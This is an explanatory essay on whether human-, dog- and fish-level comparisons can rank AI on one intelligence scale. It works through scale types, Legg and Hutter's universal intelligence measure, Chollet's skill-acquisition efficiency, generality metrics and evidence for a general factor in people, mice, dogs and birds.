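# Can intelligence be measured on a single scale? Human-level, dog-level and fish-level as benchmarks for AI

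## What "human-level", "dog-level" and "fish-level" claim, and what a scale is

People often describe how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by comparing it with a living creature. They call it "human-level", for example, or say that it has not yet reached the level of a dog. "Fish-level" means something lower still. These comparisons imply a single scale from simple minds to clever ones, with dogs above fish and below people. If such a scale exists, researchers can try to place a machine on it. Otherwise, many disputes about how far AI has come are about several different things at once.

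In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that AI still lacked something big that it needed "to reach not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence", in the wording of TheWrap's *Dogs Are Smarter Than Current Artificial Intelligence, Meta AI Chief Says*. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within days the head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

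AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns paid work rather than thinking in general, and it requires AI to outperform people, not just match them.

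LeCun's claim and Brockman's sound incompatible. If AI is less intelligent than dogs, and dogs are less intelligent than people, then AI is less intelligent than people and nobody should be calling it AGI. The remarks were made three years apart, and the models of 2026 do far more than those of 2023. That removes only some of the conflict, because the notes to a December 2025 interview with LeCun, *EP20* (2025), still give dog-level intelligence, not human-level, as the hardest problem in AI.

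But the reasoning works only if "less intelligent" means the same thing at every step. In 2023 LeCun complained that systems that learn only from text cannot learn to load a dishwasher, according to Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023). OpenAI's definition is about jobs. A machine could be worse than a dog at finding its way around a kitchen and better than most people at drafting contracts, in which case both men could be right.

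### What the claims take for granted

Claims of this sort run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether intelligence fits on a single scale, where every mind, human, animal or artificial, ranks above, below or level with every other. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find this assumption throughout discussions of AI progress and reject it. In the picture they describe, "narrow" AI sits below people, AGI roughly level with them and superintelligence above. The chess computer Deep Blue counts as narrow, and therefore as below us, because it could only play chess, even though it played better than we do. A place on the scale therefore depends on breadth as well as skill, and somebody has to decide how much breadth counts.

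Another question is whether generality has a threshold, as floating does for a boat, or only degrees, like the size of a vocabulary. "AGI has arrived" seems to imply a threshold. Brockman himself was less definite at the same launch, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). This question is separate from whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale, though the two are easy to confuse because a threshold looks like a mark on a line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that generality is a matter of degree but doesn't vary along a single line, because a system can handle more or fewer goals in more or fewer environments, and there are a great many of each. Someone might also think that a mind either has the capacity to learn new kinds of task or lacks it, and still decline to rank the minds that have it.

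"Dog-level" works as a level only if dogs have a fairly stable place on the scale and researchers know where it is. It also isn't obvious why any particular species should be the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so why aren't they the standard for AGI? Comparisons with animals can still be useful without a single scale. LeCun has also compared AI with cats, and the passage quoted in the Language Log post *LLM vs. a cat?* mostly lists what a cat can do: remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little. An engineer could work through those abilities one at a time without deciding how intelligent a cat is overall.

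### Kinds of scale

Even someone who is sure that a single scale exists has to say what kind of scale it is, because that determines which claims make sense.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Degrees Celsius work like this, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured, and "twice as much" has no meaning without one. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which is not double, and in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the warmer one is only about 3.5 per cent above the cooler.

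Exam marks are harder to classify than temperature, because the same number can belong to one kind of scale as a record of what happened in the exam and to a weaker kind as a measure of the person. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The marks form a ratio scale of correct answers, so the first person got 50 per cent more right. But they don't form a ratio scale of mathematical ability, and it would be absurd to conclude that the first person is 50 per cent better at maths. Zero on the test doesn't mean knowing no mathematics, nor do full marks mean knowing all of it.

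"Smarter than" needs only an ordinal scale, and so does "dog-level", provided that dogs have a place in the order. "Improving faster" needs an interval scale because it compares the sizes of two gains. So do "halfway from a dog to a human" and the claim that the gap between a fish and a dog is larger than the gap between a dog and a person. "Twice as smart" needs a ratio scale.

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test one year, 40 the next and 50 the year after. The gains are 20 and then 10, so progress seems to be slowing. If the examiners then give more marks for the hardest questions and fewer for the easy ones, the same answers might score 10, 20 and 50. The gains are now 10 and then 30, so progress seems to be speeding up. Both marking schemes put the three years in the same order. If only that order is reliable, the scores can't show whether progress is slowing or speeding up.

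Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence, one of the best-known ideas about AI, presupposes that minds have a linear order, since otherwise there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. The curve also requires a scale with a true zero, because exponential growth is growth by a constant proportion. Accepting that an AI is "smarter than a dog" therefore gives no grounds for drawing the curve.

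### Tests and what they measure

Researchers can't observe intelligence directly, so they rely on test scores. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A maths exam in a language the pupils can barely read has poor construct validity, however carefully the teacher marks it. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives much the same result each time a person sits it, and still measure the wrong thing.

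*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes two steps from a score to a conclusion, first from the score to whatever the test was measuring, and then from that to what people cared about. Claims about order usually still hold after both steps. Whoever gets more marks is probably better at maths, as long as the connections are positive. Claims about distance or proportion need connections that are close to laws. Sprinting roughly meets this requirement, so someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Intelligence looks much more like football than sprinting. A coach can time a player's running on a flawless ratio scale, and running faster does help, but a player who doubled their speed would not be twice as good at football.

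Whether a higher score means "probably better" depends on who is taking the test. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this plainly does not establish human-level AGI. They allow that in people, skill at such puzzles may go along with some wider set of abilities. But a correlation within one species gives little reason to expect the same wider abilities in a machine that acquired its puzzle-solving skill differently, just as a dog's failure on a written test would give little reason to think the dog was stupid. So even the modest ordinal claim that a system is "below a dog" requires a test that measures the same ability in both.

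### When neither system is ahead

Three AI systems take the same three hypothetical tests, which have perfect construct validity and a maximum of 100 marks each.

| System | Language | Navigation | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 55 |

Each row is a capability profile, a list of separate scores, one for each ability, that nobody has added up into one number.

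A is better than B at language and navigation and equal to it at puzzles. A therefore dominates B, which means that it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Anyone who gives some weight to each ability will rank A above B, regardless of whether they think language matters more than navigation.

A is far better than C with language and slightly better at puzzles, but C is far better at navigation, so their profiles alone don't rank them. To rank them, somebody has to choose weights. A firm that wants help in its office might give language 50 per cent of the total, puzzles 30 and navigation 20, in which case A scores 71 and C scores 49.5. A team building rescue robots could just as reasonably give navigation 50 per cent, puzzles 30 and language 20, and then A scores 56 and C scores 67.5.

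The profiles don't justify calling A and C roughly level. C is ahead of both A and B on navigation and behind both on the rest. If that pattern made two systems level, C would be level with both A and B, even though A is above B. "Incomparable" is more accurate, but a single scale doesn't allow for it, because on a single scale any mind must be above, below or level with any other.

Even equal weights depend on how somebody has chosen to divide the abilities into tests. With three equally weighted tests, A averages 63.3 and C averages 58.3, so A wins. Suppose the test-makers split navigation into two tests, one with mazes and one with moving obstacles, and each system gets its old navigation mark on both. Across the four tests, A averages 57.5 and C averages 66.3, so C wins, although neither system has changed.

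Comparing averages also requires marks that are more than ordinal. In the three-test example, if stricter examiners cut A's navigation mark from 40 to 20 and B's from 30 to 15 but leave C's at 90, the order on navigation stays the same, yet A's average falls to 56.7 and C takes the lead. "Smarter than" needs only an ordinal scale when it refers to a single ability, but judging who is "smarter overall" by adding up scores requires the differences between scores to mean something. Dominance doesn't require this, and A beats B under both the strict and the lenient marking.

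Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point more generally. They write that one model of general intelligence might give a system a level of 3.56, but there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. Three invented systems can't support a claim that strong, because the example depends on C being so lopsided. If abilities mostly rise and fall together, most pairs of minds will look like A and B, and people with quite different priorities will still rank nearly all of them the same way. We would have to test real minds to find out how often pairs of them resemble A and C instead. In the meantime, someone who wants a ranking can take the weights from a purpose, as the office and the robot builders did, or from a definition of intelligence that fixes them in advance, though those weights are only as good as the definition.

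## Definitions that reduce intelligence to one number

The most ambitious attempt to derive the weights from a definition is the formula Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, without favouring any species or culture. They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one idea, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

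An agent here is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. The environment sends it observations and numerical rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. People train dogs in much the same way, using well-timed treats because they can't explain a trick to a dog. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

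The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
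- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine, and choosing that machine amounts to choosing a programming language.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20.

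There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial can also fit those four numbers perfectly and give 58 as the next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. On this view, expecting the simple pattern is part of what we mean by intelligence, and an agent that expects simple patterns should usually do well on their test.

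Legg and Hutter's formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better, and one that also remembers its last two moves does better still. Deep Blue scores below even the agent that only keeps a table, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suspect that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

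This is a single scale in the full sense, because every agent gets a number that doesn't depend on who else took the test, and any two agents can be compared.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. In Alternate, a game that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In Repeat, a game invented for this example, it earns a reward whenever its action is the same as its previous one. Two invented agents, P and Q, play both games.

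Language 1 has a built-in command for "different from last time", so describing Alternate takes 2 bits and describing Repeat takes 4. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Alternate therefore gets a weight of 1/4 and Repeat gets 1/16. Language 2 instead has a command for "same as last time", so the weights swap.

| Agent | Reward in Alternate | Reward in Repeat | Score, language 1 | Score, language 2 |
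|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.194 |

Agent P is exactly twice as intelligent as agent Q when measured using language 1, but Q is well ahead when measured using language 2, even though the agents are unchanged and neither language is wrong.

Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Their defence starts from a theorem that changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long file. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, and the shortest programs, for which a fixed number of bits makes the most difference, carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter expect, plausibly but without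 proof, that switching between *simple* reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts it as close as you like to the top of the scale. Another reference machine puts AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, as close as you like to zero. This second machine can be built around an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. The machine gives this environment such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

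They also show that a bad reference machine can mislead AIXI itself, which needs one to judge which environments are likely. With the wrong choice, AIXI becomes convinced that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine, so it never tries anything else and never discovers its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI with a bad prior may never come to act optimally, however much experience it gains.

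Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural. Excluding them would require a definition of "natural", which nobody they cite had managed to give. One serious attempt they describe looked for the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, but it failed for mathematical reasons. Another idea is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The result therefore shows that the mathematics allows wildly different rankings, though not that sensible people would end up with them. The ranking still depends on a choice of weights, like the one facing the office and the robot builders.

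Leike and Hutter also rule out using dominance to settle the matter, even though it doesn't depend on weights. If two agents would ever act differently, some computable environment leads both to the first point where they do, then rewards one choice forever and never rewards the other. Another computable environment leads them to the same point and reverses the rewards. So when every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other, however stupid, and dominance is possible only after someone has decided which environments to leave out.

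Some critics object to the weighting itself, whatever the reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, partly because there are infinitely many environments. The deeper problem is that K can't be computed. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will run forever without producing an answer, and there is no general method for telling which ones.

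Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a flaw in the definition. They compare it with randomness, which has a precise mathematical definition even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. People test for the patterns they can think of. A practical test of intelligence could likewise try an agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with something computable, such as Levin's Kt, a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Joel Veness worked on such an approximation, but they acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

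Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test in 2010. It would adapt to whoever took it, and an examiner could stop it at any moment and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. Machines, people and animals would get exactly the same task through different interfaces, so a person might see symbols on a screen where a rat would get smells and food. That would have been close to a direct test of "dog-level". According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the prototype could be given to different kinds of test-taker, but it "does not measure intelligence properly", which means it had poor construct validity.

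### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine any measure of general intelligence. They show, roughly, that all learning algorithms do equally well on average when every possible problem is given the same weight.

Suppose a light has flashed red five times and a learner has to predict whether the next flash will be red or green. Half of the possible sequences that begin with five reds continue with red. If every sequence is equally likely, a learner that predicts red will be right half the time, and so will one that predicts green. More experience doesn't help, because the same is true after five thousand reds.

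*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the no free lunch theorem to argue that there can be no general-purpose algorithm. It identifies the weak point of that argument as the assumption that all problems are equally likely. If they were, the past would never be evidence about the future, and dogs and people could learn nothing. The real world isn't a uniform sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure.

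Under the theorem, no agent can be better than all others on average over all conceivable problems, with no assumptions about which problems matter or are likely. This doesn't show that a dog is as intelligent as a person, or that a system can't be good at a very wide range of real tasks. Every agent ties when all problems have equal weight. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this by giving simple environments more weight, but those weights depend on a reference machine, and someone has to justify the choice of weights.

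### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accepts that the choice is unavoidable and makes it openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that the bigger mistake is to measure skill at all. When a person plays chess brilliantly, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about the chess computer Deep Blue, because its engineers did the learning.

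According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. His example is a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game. It would still have almost no ability to deal with situations unlike its examples, and more data would not improve that ability.

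Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little a system needs in order to become good at something new. Leaving out some averaging, the contribution of each task to a system's score is:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already has before any training, which Chollet measures as the fraction of the information in a good solution that the system already contains. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Repeating a lesson adds to a learner's experience only if the learner did not fully take it in the first time. Generalisation difficulty, which lies between 0 and 1, is how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that would have handled the training examples perfectly. If that program also passes the final test, the difficulty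 is zero and the task does not measure intelligence.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2 for the first learner and 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.5 for the second. The first scores four times as high, although both would do equally well on a final exam.

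The two definitions can disagree completely about the same machine, such as a gigantic look-up table containing a good response to every situation it will ever face. Legg and Hutter discuss such a table and say they don't care how the machine works. By their definition, it is highly intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. It scores close to zero on Chollet's measure, because it had all the answers from the start and learned nothing. Legg and Hutter's measure does favour quick learners, since slow ones miss out on reward, but speed of learning counts only through its results. An employer who knows exactly which jobs need doing has reason to prefer a measure of results, while Chollet's is more useful for judging how a system will cope with work its makers never foresaw.

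One can accept Chollet's point about learning without agreeing that intelligence is only efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that such a "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to one thing. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. His formula isn't a practical test because it measures information by the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute.

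Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. They want to measure every possible mind on one absolute scale, but he thinks intelligence exists only over some range of tasks. He compares it with physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and sit-ups too, so "fit" is a useful word, but even the fittest person can't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three, and can barely do it at all in four.

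Chollet concludes that a test for AI should use tasks that matter to people and assume only the knowledge that people are born with. He draws on a theory in developmental psychology that infants have an innate grasp of objects, of other agents and their goals, of small numbers and of simple geometry. He built a collection of puzzles called ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on that basis. The theory holds that many animals share this innate knowledge, so a similar test might in principle suit them. But Chollet acknowledges that the value his formula gives each task is subjective. If dogs quickly learn things that people don't care about, such as telling strangers apart by smell, their score won't rise. Chollet's number can measure how close a system is to human-like intelligence, but any ranking of dogs, people and machines by that number would use people as the standard.

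### Capability and generality as separate numbers

People usually use "general intelligence" to mean both how hard a problem a system can solve and how reliably it solves easier ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure these separately. They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is how close the curve comes to complete success up to some level of difficulty and complete failure beyond it. Both numbers describe an individual, unlike the general factor, which psychologists derive from a whole group's scores.

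If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then capability, Ψ, is the integral of ψ(h) over all difficulties. A second integral, M, uses h·ψ(h) instead, which gives success on harder tasks more weight. The spread of the ψ(h) curve is √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to +1.

Here are three invented systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

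| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Y | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

For Y, capability is half of 10, or 5, and M is half of 50, or 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. All three systems have the same capability, and if the tasks are evenly spread over the difficulties, they also have the same average mark. X fails the hard tasks and Z fails the easy ones, so a task's difficulty is enough to predict whether either system will fail it. Difficulty doesn't help predict whether Y will fail. Y may well be good at one kind of task and hopeless at another, for example, and the curve reflects this without anyone having to sort the tasks into kinds first.

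This way of measuring also shows when a single scale would be justified. If two systems both have perfect generality, the more capable one solves every task the other solves, so within that set of tasks they can be ranked by capability without weighting the tasks. Whether a single scale suits real people, animals and machines depends on how close they come to perfect generality.

People didn't come very close in the experiments. When 496 people attempted maze puzzles, their average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below zero, meaning they failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. On letter series (a, d, g, j and so on), 48 people averaged 0.45. That score is impressive because the difficulty ratings came from Levin's Kt, a purely mathematical measure that takes no account of what people find hard. It is some of the best evidence that a theory of complexity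 can apply to actual minds. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well on the letter series, solving some hard ones, but were less general than most of the people because they missed easy series of other kinds.

The animal results are more limited. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most did about equally well however many smells there were, so their generality was low. A rat with a fixed memory capacity would have done well up to some number of smells and then failed. People were more capable and more general than macaque monkeys and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures, but the range of difficulty was narrow and the data came from only five monkeys.

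Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals or the AI systems of the time. In nearly all their data, they found no trade-off between capability and generality. The comparison with AI is now mostly of historical interest, since the machines included simple pattern-finders and image classifiers, and today's models are far more capable. On one benchmark of simple environments with rewards, however, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. The benchmark probably left out most of what people are good at, so few people would take this result as evidence that the programs were as clever as humans.

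A harder problem is deciding how to rate difficulty. The same study compared 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. The most capable program was a neural network under one measure of how hard each flower was to classify, but a much simpler statistical method, a linear discriminant, under another, equally standard measure. The choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula changes the winner in much the same way.

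Capability is also measured in units of difficulty, so a capability of 11 on letter series has no meaning on mazes. Comparing the two would require one measure of difficulty for all tasks, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave to future research. Hernández-Orallo later took a different approach with another group in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The paper rates each task by how much it demands of various abilities, using fixed scales that don't depend on which systems take the test. A system then gets a level for each ability, and these levels make up its capability profile.

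## The general factor in people and other animals

Test scores can also provide reasonable weights for a single scale if abilities mostly rise and fall together. For more than a century, psychologists have been collecting evidence on whether abilities do.

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the rest. Psychologists express such a link as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When the scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

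In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) count the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, among the most replicated findings in research on how people differ. They credit its wide acceptance to John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 sets of test data. The finding was not inevitable. Good chess players, for example, might have had small vocabularies because they spent time on chess that they could have spent reading.

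### From correlations to a single number

The general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that best summarises those correlations in a given group of test-takers. Researchers often look for it using principal component analysis. They first rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 1, so the total variance of n tests is n. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. This weighted sum is the first component, and each test's correlation with it is called that test's loading.

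If every pair of tests correlates at r, and r is positive, the best weights are equal and the first component's share of the variance is:

(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If three tests each have a variance of 1 and all correlate at 0.5, the sum of their scores has a variance of 6, of which 3 comes from the tests themselves and 3 from the correlations between them. Weighting the scores equally, so that the squared weights are 1/3 each and sum to 1, reduces the variance from 6 to 2. This is 67 per cent of the three tests' total variance of 3.

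If four tests correlate with one another at only 0.185, the first component still explains 39 per cent of the variance. It would explain 25 per cent if the tests were completely uncorrelated. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) mentions 30 per cent as the level above which a factor on which all tasks load positively can count as g. But three completely uncorrelated tests give 33 per cent, so the percentage on its own is not evidence of a general factor.

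Adding tests lowers the share. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55 per cent instead of 67, and with very many tests the share approaches r itself. Factor analysis, a related method, models only the variance that tests have in common. With equal correlations its figure is r, which is zero for unrelated tests. A study that reports 30 per cent from factor analysis may therefore have found stronger correlations than one that reports 39 per cent from principal components.

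A positive manifold helps someone who wants a single scale by making it more common for one person to beat another on every test, but this becomes rarer as tests are added. Suppose two people picked at random take three tests, with scores that follow a bell curve. One person beats the other on all three in a quarter of such pairs if the tests are unrelated, and in half if the tests correlate at 0.5. With ten tests correlated at 0.5, the share falls to 18 per cent.

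Weighted totals rank people much more consistently. The office and the robot builders gave language, puzzles and navigation very different weights. Yet among people whose scores on the three tests correlate at 0.5, the two totals would correlate at 0.93, so both employers would put most applicants in nearly the same order. This is the best statistical argument for a single scale. It doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence, but it applies only if the applicants come from a group in which the test scores correlate this way.

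### What might produce the correlations

The simplest explanation is that every test draws on one underlying capacity, so people who have more of it do better on all of them.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such capacity is needed. If the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of three such tests will account for 67 per cent of the variance, as before, although this imaginary mind has no general capacity.

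Another possibility is that abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of books, and the books improve the child's reasoning, which makes it easier to work out new words. Han van der Maas and others published a model of this kind in 2006. Burkart and colleagues say it could apply to animals too, because bigger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to reinforce one another.

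*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) also surveys the theory that weakness in one process limits how well the others work. The common cause might not be mental. *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish* (Aellen, Burkart and Bshary, 2022) discusses the idea that some individuals' whole nervous systems work better because they carry fewer harmful mutations or had fewer setbacks while growing.

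All of these theories predict a positive manifold, so finding one can't show which is right. The general factor may summarize performance without causing it, just as a consumer price index summarizes changes in thousands of prices well and helps predict wage claims but doesn't cause those changes.

In people, g has a good deal of support from outside the tests. According to Burkart and colleagues, it predicts school results, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do. It is associated with brain size and the thickness of the cortex, and its average correlation with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, is 0.72. These findings make it hard to dismiss g as a quirk of test design, but they don't show what it is, because someone with many mental processes working well would also tend to do well at school.

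Whether the scale can extend beyond people depends partly on which theory of g is right. If g reflects a single underlying capacity, another kind of mind might have more or less of it. If g comes from overlapping processes or from the way children develop, it is a by-product of how human minds are built, and a mind built differently may have nothing that corresponds to it.

### The search for g in animals

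Studying animals can show how far the pattern extends. One long-standing view is that their minds are collections of specialised modules, each evolved for a particular problem. Burkart and colleagues give the example of digging wasps, which measure a hole before placing a larva and its food inside. If interrupted partway through, a wasp has to restart the sequence. If an animal's mind consisted only of such modules, we would have little reason to expect an individual that was good at one task to be good at another.

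Burkart and colleagues concluded in 2017 that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. But they distinguished g, a statistical result, from the broader ability to reason and behave flexibly. Because a positive manifold alone is not enough to establish the broader ability, they proposed criteria for deciding whether a factor found in animals corresponds to it. They judged that work on rodents was increasingly meeting these criteria, while researchers studying primates and birds had hardly begun to apply them.

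Mice provide some of the most consistent results. Flaim and Blaisdell describe experiments in which Louis Matzel's group gave mice five tasks that tested different kinds of learning. Performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. Mice that did well also tended to have better working memory, as people with high g do. But most of the mice were males raised in standard laboratory conditions, so it is less clear what a more varied population would show.

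The best evidence from dogs comes from a more recent study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), in which Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues tested 129 pet dogs on seven tasks. The tasks included getting food out of a toy, reaching into a transparent box from the correct side, and remembering for 30 seconds which of five pots held a treat. Bognár and colleagues dropped measures that were unreliable or barely related to the others. In a factor analysis of the remaining five, a common factor accounted for 30 per cent of the variance. Older dogs did worse, which could by itself have produced the correlations, but the factor still accounted for 28 per cent after they removed the effect of age.

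They also compared three models using results from 72 dogs that retook the tests. The best-fitting model had a general factor above two narrower abilities, one for solving problems independently and one for learning from rewards. Models with only the general factor, or only the two narrower abilities, fitted less well. A separate task provided the kind of outside check that a factor needs. In it, 59 of the dogs had to learn which side of the experimenter a full plate would be on, and those with higher general scores needed fewer trials (a correlation of −0.42). But dogs with higher scores were also more active, more interested in new objects and better trained, so the factor may partly reflect temperament or experience.

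The evidence from birds is more mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, remembering a colour for a few seconds, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, and reacting quickly. The correlations weren't all positive. The first two components explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance, and neither had positive loadings on every task. When they left out reaction time, every remaining measure loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44 to 45 per cent. The reaction-time task couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move, which was a reason to leave it out. But only four measures remained, two of them from the same memory task, and learning picture pairs was weakly related to the component.

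Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, show that the choice of tasks can determine whether a study finds a general factor. They gave 31 pheasant chicks nine tasks and found no significant general factor. But when they analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 sets produced a significant factor, which accounted for 28 to 35 per cent of the variance.

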